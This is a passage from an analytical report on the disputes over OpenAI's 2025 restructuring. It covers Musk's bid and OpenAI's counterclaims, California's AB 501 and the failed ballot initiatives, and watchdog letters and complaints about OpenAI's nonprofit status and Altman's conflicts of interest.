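| Up to $78.5 billion | Chan Loui's upper estimate of the nonprofit's right to future profits, without control | 50% of the October 2024 valuation |
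| $97.4 billion | Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets, including control | 62% of the October 2024 valuation, or 32% of the April 2025 one |
| $130 billion | The nonprofit's stake after the restructuring, with control kept | 26% of the October 2025 valuation |

If Chan Loui's upper estimate was right, the bidders offered about $19 billion for control and anything else the nonprofit had. But a bid is good evidence of value only if the bidder would really pay it. OpenAI gave several reasons for doubt:

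- The letter included no evidence of financing, and none of the investors had examined the business.
- The bidders said they had relied on OpenAI's financial projections, which OpenAI had never published or given to them.
- Ron Baron, one of the investors, told CNBC that he had committed $5 million. He suggested that the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
- The price was apparently a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

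Birchall's testimony didn't help. He could not remember who had chosen the number, and as far as he knew none of the bidders had internal OpenAI documents. Gonzalez Rogers questioned him herself with the jury out of the room. When he told her how he had approached investors, she replied that he must have been very convincing then, but added, "You're not very convincing today." *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (Swift, 2026) reported that she later said she would strike his testimony about the bid.

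Musk's lawyers had also said, within days of the offer, that he would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. He had tried to back out of a large purchase before. In 2022 he offered $44 billion for Twitter and then changed his mind, and the company's board, which Taylor chaired, sued to make him go through with it (Fortune, 2025). The case suggests that Musk's offers are a poor guide to what he thinks something is worth, though it doesn't prove that his bid for OpenAI was fake, since he eventually bought Twitter.

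OpenAI's board commissioned legal and financial analyses and unanimously rejected the $97 billion offer on February 14. This was defensible, since a charity's directors don't have to sell to the highest bidder if the sale would harm its purpose. But the refusal was awkward for a board that had treated the restructuring as a matter of getting full value. If the board turned down the offer because of who would be in charge afterwards, then control matters in a way that price doesn't capture, as Not for Private Gain argued two months later.

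### Musk, Zuckerberg and the subpoena to Meta

A week before the bid, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, texted Musk to offer help with the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting program Musk was leading. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested calling him the next day. The exchange became public in March 2026, when Rogelberg (2026) reported on newly unsealed court documents in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*.

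OpenAI served Meta with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on June 18, 2025, according to Quartz. OpenAI wanted Meta's communications about any bid for OpenAI and about the restructuring, and told the court that these would "shed light on the motivations for the bid", CTV News reported.

Meta refused OpenAI's request for documents, saying its files could hold "no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk" because it had not joined his bid. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported from the same court filing that neither Meta nor Zuckerberg had signed the bidders' letter. Musk's lawyers also opposed the request, saying that OpenAI already had his documents and xAI's. OpenAI answered that many of the conversations had been oral, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents*.

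In late August, a magistrate judge, who handles preliminary disputes for the trial judge, ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for any further evidence about Musk's bid or Meta's role in it (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

Meta's reasoning was weak, because a company can help a bidder without becoming one. But the texts don't look much like coordination either. Musk raised the idea with Zuckerberg as a new question more than seven weeks after Meta had written to Bonta. If the two had been running a joint campaign against OpenAI, Zuckerberg would probably have known about the bid already. The public evidence so far shows one invitation, which Meta did not take up, and nobody has published an account of any phone call the two men may have had.

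### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on April 9, 2025, accusing them of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and partners. It described a long campaign of lawsuits, social media attacks and demands for records, ending with a "sham bid" meant to disrupt the restructuring. Toberoff had given the offer letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. OpenAI wanted the court to make Musk stop and pay damages.

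Toberoff replied that if the board had genuinely considered the bid, it would have seen how serious it was, according to IMPO's *OpenAI Countersues Elon Musk in Dispute Over ChatGPT Maker's Business Ambitions*.

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, and she refused on August 12, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. California protects what people say as part of a lawsuit, even when it harms the other side. *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) explains that Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's promotion of the bid in the media too far removed from the lawsuit to get this protection.

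This ruling let the claims continue but did not decide whether the bid was a sham. The 2026 jury did not decide that either, and the counterclaims appear to be unresolved. After the verdict, attention moved to a possible second trial phase on Musk's competition claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

OpenAI might find it hard to prove much damage. It spent time and money responding to the bid, but the bid evidently did not deter investors, who by April 2025 valued the company at $300 billion, nearly twice the October figure.

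### When does a critic's motive matter?

Amelia Martella, who directs Fordham University's Corporate Law Center, told Rogelberg that she didn't necessarily disagree with Musk that the restructuring was bad for humanity. She also thought he probably wanted to control all the successful AI companies, so he had "a mixed motive for sure". Both can be true, and how much his motive should count depends on what someone wants to use it for.

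Motive is a good reason to doubt a factual claim that rests on someone's word. Musk said he had relied on promises to keep OpenAI a charity and had realized only late that Altman and Brockman were breaking them. Only he knew what he had believed, and he owned a competitor. Gonzalez Rogers therefore let OpenAI's lawyers question him about his financial incentive. She said he was asking for billions "to compete with OpenAI", according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says*. During the trial she said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

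The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, whose leaders had a great deal of money and power at stake in their version of events. Motive matters much less once there are documents. Musk's 2015 email about a parallel nonprofit is equally informative whoever produces it. Interested parties tend to leave things out, so anyone reading Musk's complaint or OpenAI's counterclaims should also look for the other side's emails.

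Motive is a poor reason to doubt a legal argument, because anyone can check the cases and statutes. Meta's claim about donors is wrong under tax law and would be just as wrong if a charity had made it. Whether *Oberly v. Kirby* lets directors give up control does not depend on who cites it. In January 2026 OpenAI called Musk's suit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", Bloomberg Government reported, but the judge still sent his charitable trust claim to a jury.

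Motives do matter, however, when someone asks to argue on other people's behalf, because a person who sues for the public decides which claims to drop and what to settle for. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*), and he was free to do so because they were his. If he had represented Californians, as Meta suggested, he could have made similar choices about their claims while competing with the defendant. His motives were therefore a good reason for Bonta to turn him down, even if all his legal arguments were correct.

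A shared motive is also weak evidence of hidden coordination. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Musk secretly directs a group of charities. If he does, the chance that they make arguments like his is, say, 95%. If he doesn't, it might still be 90%, because they have read the same cases and object to the same plan. Seeing the similarity should then raise the original 10% only to about 10.5%.

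OpenAI had a reasonable basis for asking Meta about Musk's bid, since Musk had approached Zuckerberg about it. The court had also ruled in July 2025 that the bid was relevant because it might contradict Musk's own case. OpenAI had less evidence when it suspected that Musk was funding its nonprofit critics. In May 2025 its lawyers cited only the similarity between the critics' arguments and his. Payments, shared drafts or private messages would be much stronger evidence.

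### Did the rivals help or harm the other critics?

The independent critics tried to separate themselves from Musk. Encode told the court that no party had paid for its brief, and the former employee Todor Markov wrote that his filing had nothing to do with Musk. The groups also asked for different things. EyesOnOpenAI wanted the money to go to independent charities. Not for Private Gain opposed selling control to anyone, which ruled out both Musk's bid and OpenAI's plan.

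The campaigners did not separate themselves completely from Musk. Encode and the former employees filed their briefs in support of his side, and EyesOnOpenAI used his bid as its minimum price. News coverage made the distinction between campaigners and rivals harder to see. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms joins forces with Elon Musk* (2024) announced an alliance in its headline, but the story was about a letter from Meta to Bonta. The Markup (2025) was more careful and reported Public Citizen's earlier campaign separately.

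Musk's lawsuit gave other critics useful material, such as Altman's text about canceling all equity for safety, which OpenAI had published in its dispute with Musk. His donations also let him bring the charitable trust question before a federal judge, which no charity or researcher had standing to do. Journalists and attorney general's staff could immediately understand the $97.4 billion figure he offered, even if they doubted that he would pay it.

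Musk's involvement gave OpenAI an easy way to avoid its other critics' arguments. In their reply to the coalition, OpenAI's lawyers wrote at length about Musk but did not answer the complaint about open source. This probably did little to hurt the critics' case with the attorneys general, who had begun their own inquiries in 2024 and could judge the arguments for themselves. It did more harm to the small nonprofits, which had to spend time explaining that they did not work for Musk.

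## Could lawmakers or voters have blocked the plan?

The attorneys general could only apply existing law, which did not clearly forbid what OpenAI wanted to do. A new law could have forbidden it. In California, the legislature can pass a law, or citizens can put one on the ballot if they collect enough signatures, and OpenAI's opponents tried both.

### A bill that lasted ten days

On March 24, 2025, Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, filed an amendment to Assembly Bill 501 that would have banned conversions like OpenAI's. Until then, the bill had been a minor proposal about how many people must sign certain nonprofits' founding documents.

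The new text applied to any "startup venture capital nonprofit". According to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026), which collects every version of the bill, this meant a charity that met at least three of these conditions within ten years:

- It took in $100 million or more over any five years.
- It owned or controlled for-profit companies that had raised more than $1 billion from outsiders.
- Its directors, officers or employees had a stake in those companies, or a promise of one.
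- Most of its board left within 12 months.
- It paid its directors, officers and key employees more than $5 million in total in one year.
- Pay made up more than 75% of its spending in one year.

OpenAI met the California bill's criteria because it had raised billions through its subsidiary, given employees a stake in that subsidiary, and lost most of its board after firing Altman. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) mentioned only the revenue threshold, which made the bill sound broader than it was.

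Such a charity could not have become a for-profit company, including a PBC, or transferred a total of more than $100 million in assets to one over five years. The limit on transfers mattered more because OpenAI's nonprofit was going to remain a nonprofit. It planned to swap its interest in the subsidiary for shares, and the bill counted an exchange as a transfer. The limit would probably have applied to the revised plan of May 2025 too.

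Supporters collected signatures on an open letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, signed it along with Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion*, a post promoting the letter, described the aim as holding nonprofits to the commitments in their charters.

On April 3, Papan replaced the bill's entire text with one about aircraft liens, the claims that a repair shop or hangar has on a plane when the owner doesn't pay. In counties without a newspaper, anyone selling such a plane would have to post notices in five public places instead of three. She did not announce the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). The bill later changed again and became law in September 2026 as a measure against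 filing false liens to harass public officials.

### Why did Papan drop it?

Marcus's *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*, the main early account of the suspicions, reports that Papan's office confirmed the change was real and not a clerical error. This confirmation does not explain why the change was made.

Marcus also repeated a rumor that Altman had called Papan just before the change, but he named no source and asked journalists to find out what had happened. Lobbying could explain the change, since tens of billions of dollars were at stake and the text disappeared within ten days. Papan may also have learned that her bill was badly drafted, or preferred to leave the matter to Bonta's investigation. Even proof of a call would do little to establish why the text was removed, because companies routinely lobby legislators about bills that affect them.

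The bill would probably have come too late. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they pass, unless two thirds of each house votes to make them urgent, and Papan's text did not include an urgency clause. OpenAI closed its restructuring about two months before the ban would have begun. A pending bill might still have strengthened Bonta's position in the negotiations or worried investors, but OpenAI could also have responded by closing sooner.

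### Who was behind CANI?

One of the bill's backers was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), about which little is publicly known. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, named Becky Warren as CANI's spokesperson and reported OpenAI's allegation that the group may have invented its leaders' identities. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) called the group anonymous.

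OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind CANI. It tried to subpoena the group and in July 2025 accused it of breaking state lobbying laws (Newsmax, *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, 2025). No public record establishes who paid for CANI's work on the bill.

CANI's later fundraising is weak evidence against the suspicion. In late 2025 its campaign website carried an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and other rich people for money. CANI would have had little need to ask Musk publicly if it already had his full support, though he could still have made smaller or earlier gifts. Whether or not he did, CANI should have been more open about its own leaders and donors, because it was demanding accountability from a charity.

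### The ballot initiative

CANI next campaigned for a ballot initiative, a proposed law that voters decide on directly. Poornima Ramarao filed it on December 1, 2025, with CANI as sponsor. Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower who died in November 2024.

The initiative's first draft covered research nonprofits with more than $1 billion in assets. It would have created a state board that could reverse any conversion since January 1, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The board would have included a Nobel laureate, two professors and up to two former employees of the organizations it regulated.

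Ramarao replaced this draft in January with a 52-page version, numbered 25-0032A1. The governor and other elected state officials would now choose the board's seven members, mostly from a list kept by a committee of experts. The measure applied to charities that had registered with California's attorney general or held assets in the state, so OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware would not have exempted it.

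Ramarao (2026) wrote the central idea of Not for Private Gain into the definitions of the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*. Under the measure, a nonprofit's control over a company would itself be a charitable asset, separate from any shares. The definition of "conversion" included setting up a for-profit company that a nonprofit still controls, which is what OpenAI had just done. The measure would also have given the force of law to agreements between converting charities and the attorney general.

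The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) did not list a general power to undo conversions in its summary of this version, but it described a penalty that could have been as drastic. A company that broke its agreement with the attorney general would have owed at least the fair market value of all its assets, which for OpenAI could have meant hundreds of billions of dollars. The money would have had to fund charitable work matching the original nonprofit's mission.

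The proposal also set fines ranging from $25,000 a month for missing reports to $20 million for evading the law. If the state wasn't pursuing a violation, any member of the public could sue and keep 25% to 50% of the penalty, or $5 million to $10 million of the maximum fine. This would have solved the standing problem that had kept most critics out of court, but it would also have attracted people who mainly wanted the money.

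The board would also have had to approve any major expansion of an advanced AI system's capabilities. That went well beyond protecting charitable assets. It would have made the board a regulator of AI development, but only for companies that came out of a charity, so Google could have trained a more powerful model without the board's approval.

The state's analysts expected the measure to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would generally have covered the cost. The analysts also said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of the measure.

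### Why it never reached the voters

Ramarao needed 546,651 valid signatures, 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), she could start collecting on February 4, 2026, and had until August 3.

To get on the November ballot, however, she had to collect signatures much faster. The state had to finish checking them by June 25, and it advised campaigns to submit them by April 17 if officials were going to check only a sample. That left her about ten weeks, so she needed roughly 7,600 signatures a day.

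Campaigns usually pay people to collect this many signatures. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) put the average cost in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, Ramarao's measure would have cost about $8.2 million to qualify. She would then have needed more money to persuade voters.

Ramarao's measure did not qualify. On August 14, 2026, Hackeling (2026), in *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*, notified county officials that the petition had too few signatures. It probably fell far short. The California Secretary of State (2026) recorded when another failed measure reached a quarter of its target but gave no such date for Ramarao's, which suggests that she never reported reaching that mark, about 137,000 signatures.

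Reaching the ballot might not have been enough to block the plan. OpenAI had filed its own initiative on chatbots and children, with a clause that would cancel other AI safety measures on the same ballot if OpenAI's got more votes. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed an initiative with a similar clause. Even with a better-known sponsor, Steyer's measure also failed to collect enough signatures.

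### Alexander Oldham's withdrawal

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience in political campaigns, filed two more initiatives on the same day as Ramarao. One would have created a commission to license and audit AI companies and decide whether they could expand their systems' capabilities. The other would have created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for benefiting the public.

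The second may not have applied to OpenAI, although it sounds as if it was written for it. According to the official summary, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, it covered only nonprofits and public benefit corporations incorporated "under California law". OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit company are both Delaware corporations.

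Oldham withdrew both measures in late February 2026, about three weeks after the state cleared them for signature gathering. According to SFist, he told Politico that he did so "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". He said he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots and had only wanted to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI.

OpenAI suspected that someone else was backing Oldham. It had found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and that his mother had invested with Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces campaign finance rules, to investigate Oldham's connections, and it questioned whether he was working with CANI.

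Oldham replied that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, that he had met Ravine a few times a decade earlier, and that he had never heard of CANI. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to what it called "a personal attack on one of our employees".

OpenAI had some reason to ask questions, since Oldham and Ramarao filed on the same day and both wanted new state bodies with power over AI companies' capabilities. But Anthropic would have been an odd secret sponsor for a commission that could block AI companies from expanding their systems. The known pressure on Oldham was OpenAI's inquiries and its complaint, both legal. They could still frighten a private person with no lawyers or staff, and OpenAI gained little from them because Oldham had no realistic way to collect half a million signatures.

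### Rules written for one company

AB 501 and Ramarao's initiative both raised the question of whether a state should write a law with one company in mind. Neither named OpenAI, but some of their provisions are hard to explain unless they were aimed at it. One singled out charities whose directors leave within a year, though such departures don't obviously make a charity more likely to misuse its assets. The first draft of the initiative would also have applied retroactively from just before OpenAI began its restructuring.

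Papan's definition was also too broad in places. A large charity with high revenue, well-paid managers and a big payroll could have met three of the six conditions without owning a company or taking venture capital. It could not then have sold a $150 million building to a business, even at a fair price.

California's 1996 law on health care conversions avoided these problems because it covered a whole sector and set conditions for conversions instead of banning them. A similar law for research charities would have been easier to defend and would have given EyesOnOpenAI much of what it wanted.

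Retroactivity was a bigger problem for the initiative than for the bill. Papan filed her text while OpenAI's plan was still a proposal, but Ramarao filed hers almost five weeks after the deal closed. By then, OpenAI had accepted conditions from two states and investors had relied on them. If voters can reopen such a settlement, future companies have less reason to negotiate one.

Ramarao answered in the initiative's findings that charitable obligations stay with the assets however a charity reorganizes. On this view, the law would only have enforced duties OpenAI already had. This is a good defense of the provisions that would have made the attorney general's agreements enforceable, but a weaker defense of the rest. The measure would have turned a company's past written statements about benefiting humanity into commitments that the board could interpret and enforce, so even an old blog post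 might have created a legal duty.

The US Constitution forbids states from punishing particular people or groups through legislation, without a trial. A law can still single someone out if it has a legitimate purpose other than punishment. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that gave the government custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, calling him "a legitimate class of one". An oversight board might have passed that test, but a penalty equal to everything a company owns would have been much harder to defend.

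### Why the attorneys general were easier to move

Bonta and Jennings could get concessions under existing law just by making a lawsuit seem possible. A bill needed majorities in both houses and the governor's signature, and its sponsor could end it with an amendment.

The initiative needed millions of dollars, and the rich people with the clearest reason to fund it included Musk and Zuckerberg, OpenAI's competitors. Taking their money would have supported OpenAI's accusation that its rivals were behind the campaign. The initiative was also very late, since OpenAI completed its restructuring more than three months before Ramarao could collect her first signature.

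## What did watchdog groups document, and what came of their complaints?

Ramarao filed her initiative after the restructuring had closed, but the consumer group Public Citizen had begun questioning OpenAI's nonprofit status nearly two years earlier, before OpenAI had published any plan. Between January 2024 and September 2025, it sent six letters on the subject, at first only to Bonta and later to Jennings as well. In the summer of 2025, a smaller watchdog, the Midas Project, helped publish an archive of complaints about OpenAI and then filed its own complaint with the federal tax authorities. These groups had no power to demand documents, so they mostly collected what other people had made public and sent it to officials who had that power.

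### Public Citizen's six letters

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, first wrote to Bonta on January 9, 2024, seven weeks after Altman's firing and return. Weissman argued in *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* that the nonprofit had fought the business it was supposed to control and lost. He wrote that if it no longer controlled the business, it no longer served its purpose, and California law allowed Bonta to ask a court to dissolve it. The value of its assets would then go to foundations working on AI ethics and safety.

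| Date | Main new point | Request |
|---|---|---|
| January 9, 2024 | The for-profit side seemed to control the nonprofit | Investigate, and dissolve the nonprofit if this was true |
| March 5, 2024 | Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Investigate quickly |
| June 6, 2024 | Safety leaders had quit, and OpenAI was dealing with companies Altman had invested in | Also start valuing the nonprofit |
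| September 30, 2024 | Control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion | Make OpenAI pay for it, and limit private ownership of AGI |
| December 17, 2024 | Altman would be on both sides of the negotiation | Send the payment to a new, independent charity |
| September 12, 2025 | OpenAI planned to give its own nonprofit a $100 billion stake | Reject the plan, or send the payment elsewhere |

Weissman compared OpenAI to Blue Cross of California a year before EyesOnOpenAI did. Like that coalition, he wanted independent charities to get the money, but he had less hope for the nonprofit than Not for Private Gain did. His March *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* predicted that even a well-chosen new board would work "in the shadow of the November purge". He asked for the nonprofit to be dissolved, which would have removed the board that was supposed to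 hold the business to its mission. That request makes sense only if the board had already stopped doing so.

In September 2024, Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* estimated that control usually accounts for 20% to 30% of a company's value. OpenAI was reportedly worth $150 billion, so 20% came to $30 billion. Weissman thought the real figure was higher, because a buyer could drop the mission and run the business for profit. That is a good reason to expect a high price, but it is also a reason not to sell, because a sale probably damages a charity's purpose if buyers will pay extra to be free of it.

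Weissman seems to have recognized that money wouldn't be enough, because he also made proposals about AGI in the same letter. He wanted OpenAI to fund an expert board that would define AGI and receive reports on the company's progress. If OpenAI built AGI, he saw "a strong argument" for transferring the technology to the State of California, which would license it for humanity's benefit. He admitted this was "unorthodox and complicated". It would also have given a state government control of a technology it had no experience running, and neither attorney general took up the idea.

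By December, news reports suggested that the nonprofit would survive and receive the payment itself. Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* objected that the nonprofit could not bargain properly with a company whose chief executive sat on the nonprofit's board. Weissman thought the problem would remain if Altman stepped out of the negotiations, because the other directors were too close to him.

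The last letter, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, came the day after OpenAI announced the $100 billion stake. In it, Weissman suggested comparing OpenAI's value with and without profit caps. If investors would have valued it at $350 billion with the caps and $500 billion without them, removing the caps would have moved about $150 billion from the nonprofit to investors, and a $100 billion stake would be too little.

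This is a sensible way to set the price, but outsiders could not work out the real numbers, and their estimates varied widely. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi quotes the Midas Project's view that the caps had entitled the nonprofit to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows". Rose Chan Loui had estimated half at most. The right estimate depends heavily on how likely OpenAI is to earn trillions of dollars, since the caps matter most in that case.

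Weissman also complained that the new structure would protect OpenAI from outside shareholders, because the nonprofit would control the company and own a very large stake in it. The reasoning in Not for Private Gain would make this protection an advantage, since outside shareholders would mostly push for profit. Weissman could see it as a drawback because he no longer expected the nonprofit to push for anything but profit either.

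### Did the attorneys general listen?

Neither attorney general appears to have answered Public Citizen publicly, but there is some evidence that California's staff read its letters. Weissman addressed his letters of March and June 2024 to Bonta and a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, who wrote to OpenAI that December to ask about its assets. According to The Markup, Lamerdin cited the clause that irrevocably dedicates those assets to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Weissman had been making a similar argument for eleven months. But the clause is in OpenAI's founding papers, and a charity regulator would not have needed Public Citizen to find it.

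Public Citizen probably had less influence on Delaware. Jennings told OpenAI in October 2024 that she was writing because of reports of a conversion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The first letter to her in Public Citizen's series came two months later.

The states rejected Public Citizen's two main requests, to dissolve the nonprofit and to send its stake to another charity. Still, Public Citizen had identified the two officials whose decisions mattered well before most other opponents did.

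### The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, both nonprofit watchdogs, published *The OpenAI Files*. According to Field, in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into the report. The report draws on more than 200 sources, including court papers, news stories, open letters and social media posts. Its four headings are restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

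Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that news outlets had already published much of the information in the OpenAI Files. Johnston and his colleagues mainly organized it, and added charts and their best guess at OpenAI's corporate structure. They had to guess, which suggests that OpenAI had published little about its structure.

The report's best evidence was OpenAI's own statements, which readers could compare without having to trust a former employee or a rival. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" and was committed to this "legally and personally". The report compared this with the December 2024 announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with those of others.

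Watchdog groups also found that OpenAI had first limited investors to 100 times their money and later let that cap rise by 20% a year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*. At that rate, the cap would pass 600 times within ten years. This supports the charge that OpenAI had been weakening its promise for some time, and it means the caps OpenAI proposed to remove in 2025 were worth less to the public than the original ones.

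The evidence on safety promises was fairly strong. OpenAI had promised its long-term safety team a fifth of its computing power, but disbanded the team after less than a year, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote as he was leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had direct knowledge of this, although he then joined a competitor, Anthropic. His posts do not show how much computing power the team got.

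The charge about directors' outside interests was weaker. The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the report, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), mentioned "significant potential conflicts of interest" among the board members overseeing the restructuring. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a director's personal stake in the deal could have shifted the burden of proof to the board. But a stake in another AI company is not necessarily a stake in this deal. Public Citizen had pointed out in 2024 that Bret Taylor had just launched a startup making AI chatbots for businesses, but it is not obvious whether such a company would gain or lose if OpenAI changed its legal form.

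The two groups were less careful in their press release than on the report's front page. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, stated as fact that Altman had "engaged in self-dealing". Johnston described OpenAI's duty to humanity as "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That is only loosely true, because a reader had no standing to enforce it.

OpenAI did not engage with the report in public, declining to comment to Field and not responding to Nolan. Johnston and his colleagues don't appear to have issued any corrections, but OpenAI's silence does not confirm what they wrote. The report's front page carried a statement that Musk, xAI, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's other competitors had given no money or help.

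### The complaint to the tax authorities

In July 2025 the Midas Project filed a complaint with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A few months earlier, Bonta's office had written that tax questions about OpenAI were for the IRS to decide.

Charities "just can't be bought and sold for the benefit of private individuals", the nonprofit consultant Donald Summers told Fortune (2024), though they may own companies, borrow money and do business with firms their directors have invested in. The rule against private inurement applies only to insiders, and an insider who gets more than fair value from a charity may have to return the excess and pay a tax on it. A broader rule on private benefit also covers outsiders but allows benefits that are only a minor side effect of charitable work.

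The complaint was mostly about Altman's two roles. He sat on the nonprofit's board and ran its business, and he could profit when OpenAI made deals with companies he had invested in, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations*. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025) names three of these companies: Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion; the biotechnology company Retro Bio; and the payments company Stripe.

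Public Citizen had raised the same problem a year earlier, using the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. OpenAI paid Altman only $65,000 a year, and he said he had no stake in the company. But Weissman (2024) told Bonta in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General* that Altman's holdings in other companies were worth at least $2.8 billion. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit, Reddit's share price rose 10% and Altman's holding gained $69 million, about a thousand times his salary.

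This looks bad, but it is not necessarily illegal. Suppose OpenAI buys electricity from Helion for $120 million when it would cost $100 million elsewhere. Helion's owners, including Altman, get $20 million that should have stayed with OpenAI, and the tax authorities would have good reason to act. If OpenAI pays $100 million, Altman may still gain a great deal, because a large customer makes Helion more valuable. But OpenAI has paid the market price, so the case against him is much harder to make.

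The complaint therefore depended on prices and contract terms that the Midas Project could not see, and on who had approved the deals. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the Reddit negotiations and its independent directors had approved the result. The *Journal* reported that Altman had stayed out of the talks with Helion. These are the usual precautions, though they are less reassuring if the directors were appointed because of the crisis that brought Altman back.

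Outsiders can easily misjudge how much of a company an investor owns. Weissman suggested that Altman might own most of Helion, because Altman had invested $375 million of the $577 million it had raised. But founders usually own shares they did not pay for, and early investors pay less per share than later ones, so an investor who supplied 65% of the money could own much less than 65% of the company.

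Federal law keeps tax investigations confidential. The IRS can confirm that it has received a complaint, but it can't tell the person who sent it whether it opened an examination or what it found. The public would normally learn of a serious result only if the agency revoked the charity's exemption, which it announces, or if the charity disclosed the matter. No public action against OpenAI has followed. The agency may have dismissed or ignored the complaint, or it may still be working on it.

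Other officials later wrote letters about Altman's investments. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about nonprofit money going into startups in which executives have a stake. Four days later, ten state attorneys general raised his outside interests with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). No public evidence connects either letter to the Midas Project's complaint.

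### The August letter and its answers

The main campaigns joined forces on August 4, 2025, when the Midas Project, EyesOnOpenAI and the lead writers of Not for Private Gain's letters published an open letter to OpenAI at openai-transparency.org. Encode (2025) reported that more than 100 people and groups signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig, Vitalik Buterin and the actor Stephen Fry. The signers also included Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, and four Nobel laureates, according to the post *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*.

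The signatories asked for "at least a basic level of transparency" and put seven questions to the company, Futurism reported. They wanted to know whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put humanity ahead of profit, and what would become of the nonprofit's control. The other questions covered much the same ground as Not for Private Gain's earlier letters, including the profit caps and the ownership of AGI. By the time the restructuring closed, the public had these answers to four of the main questions:

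| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the mission legally come before profit? | Yes for decisions about safety and security, but not for the rest of the business |
| Will the nonprofit keep control? | Partly: it can appoint and remove the company's directors but no longer manages the business directly |
| Will OpenAI keep the profit caps? | No |
| Will AGI belong to the nonprofit? | Apparently not |

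In May, before anyone signed the letter, OpenAI had answered the question about caps and told Bonta that the nonprofit would have "access to" the company's technology. Lovely, in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, took this to mean that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would be much like a commercial partner with a license.

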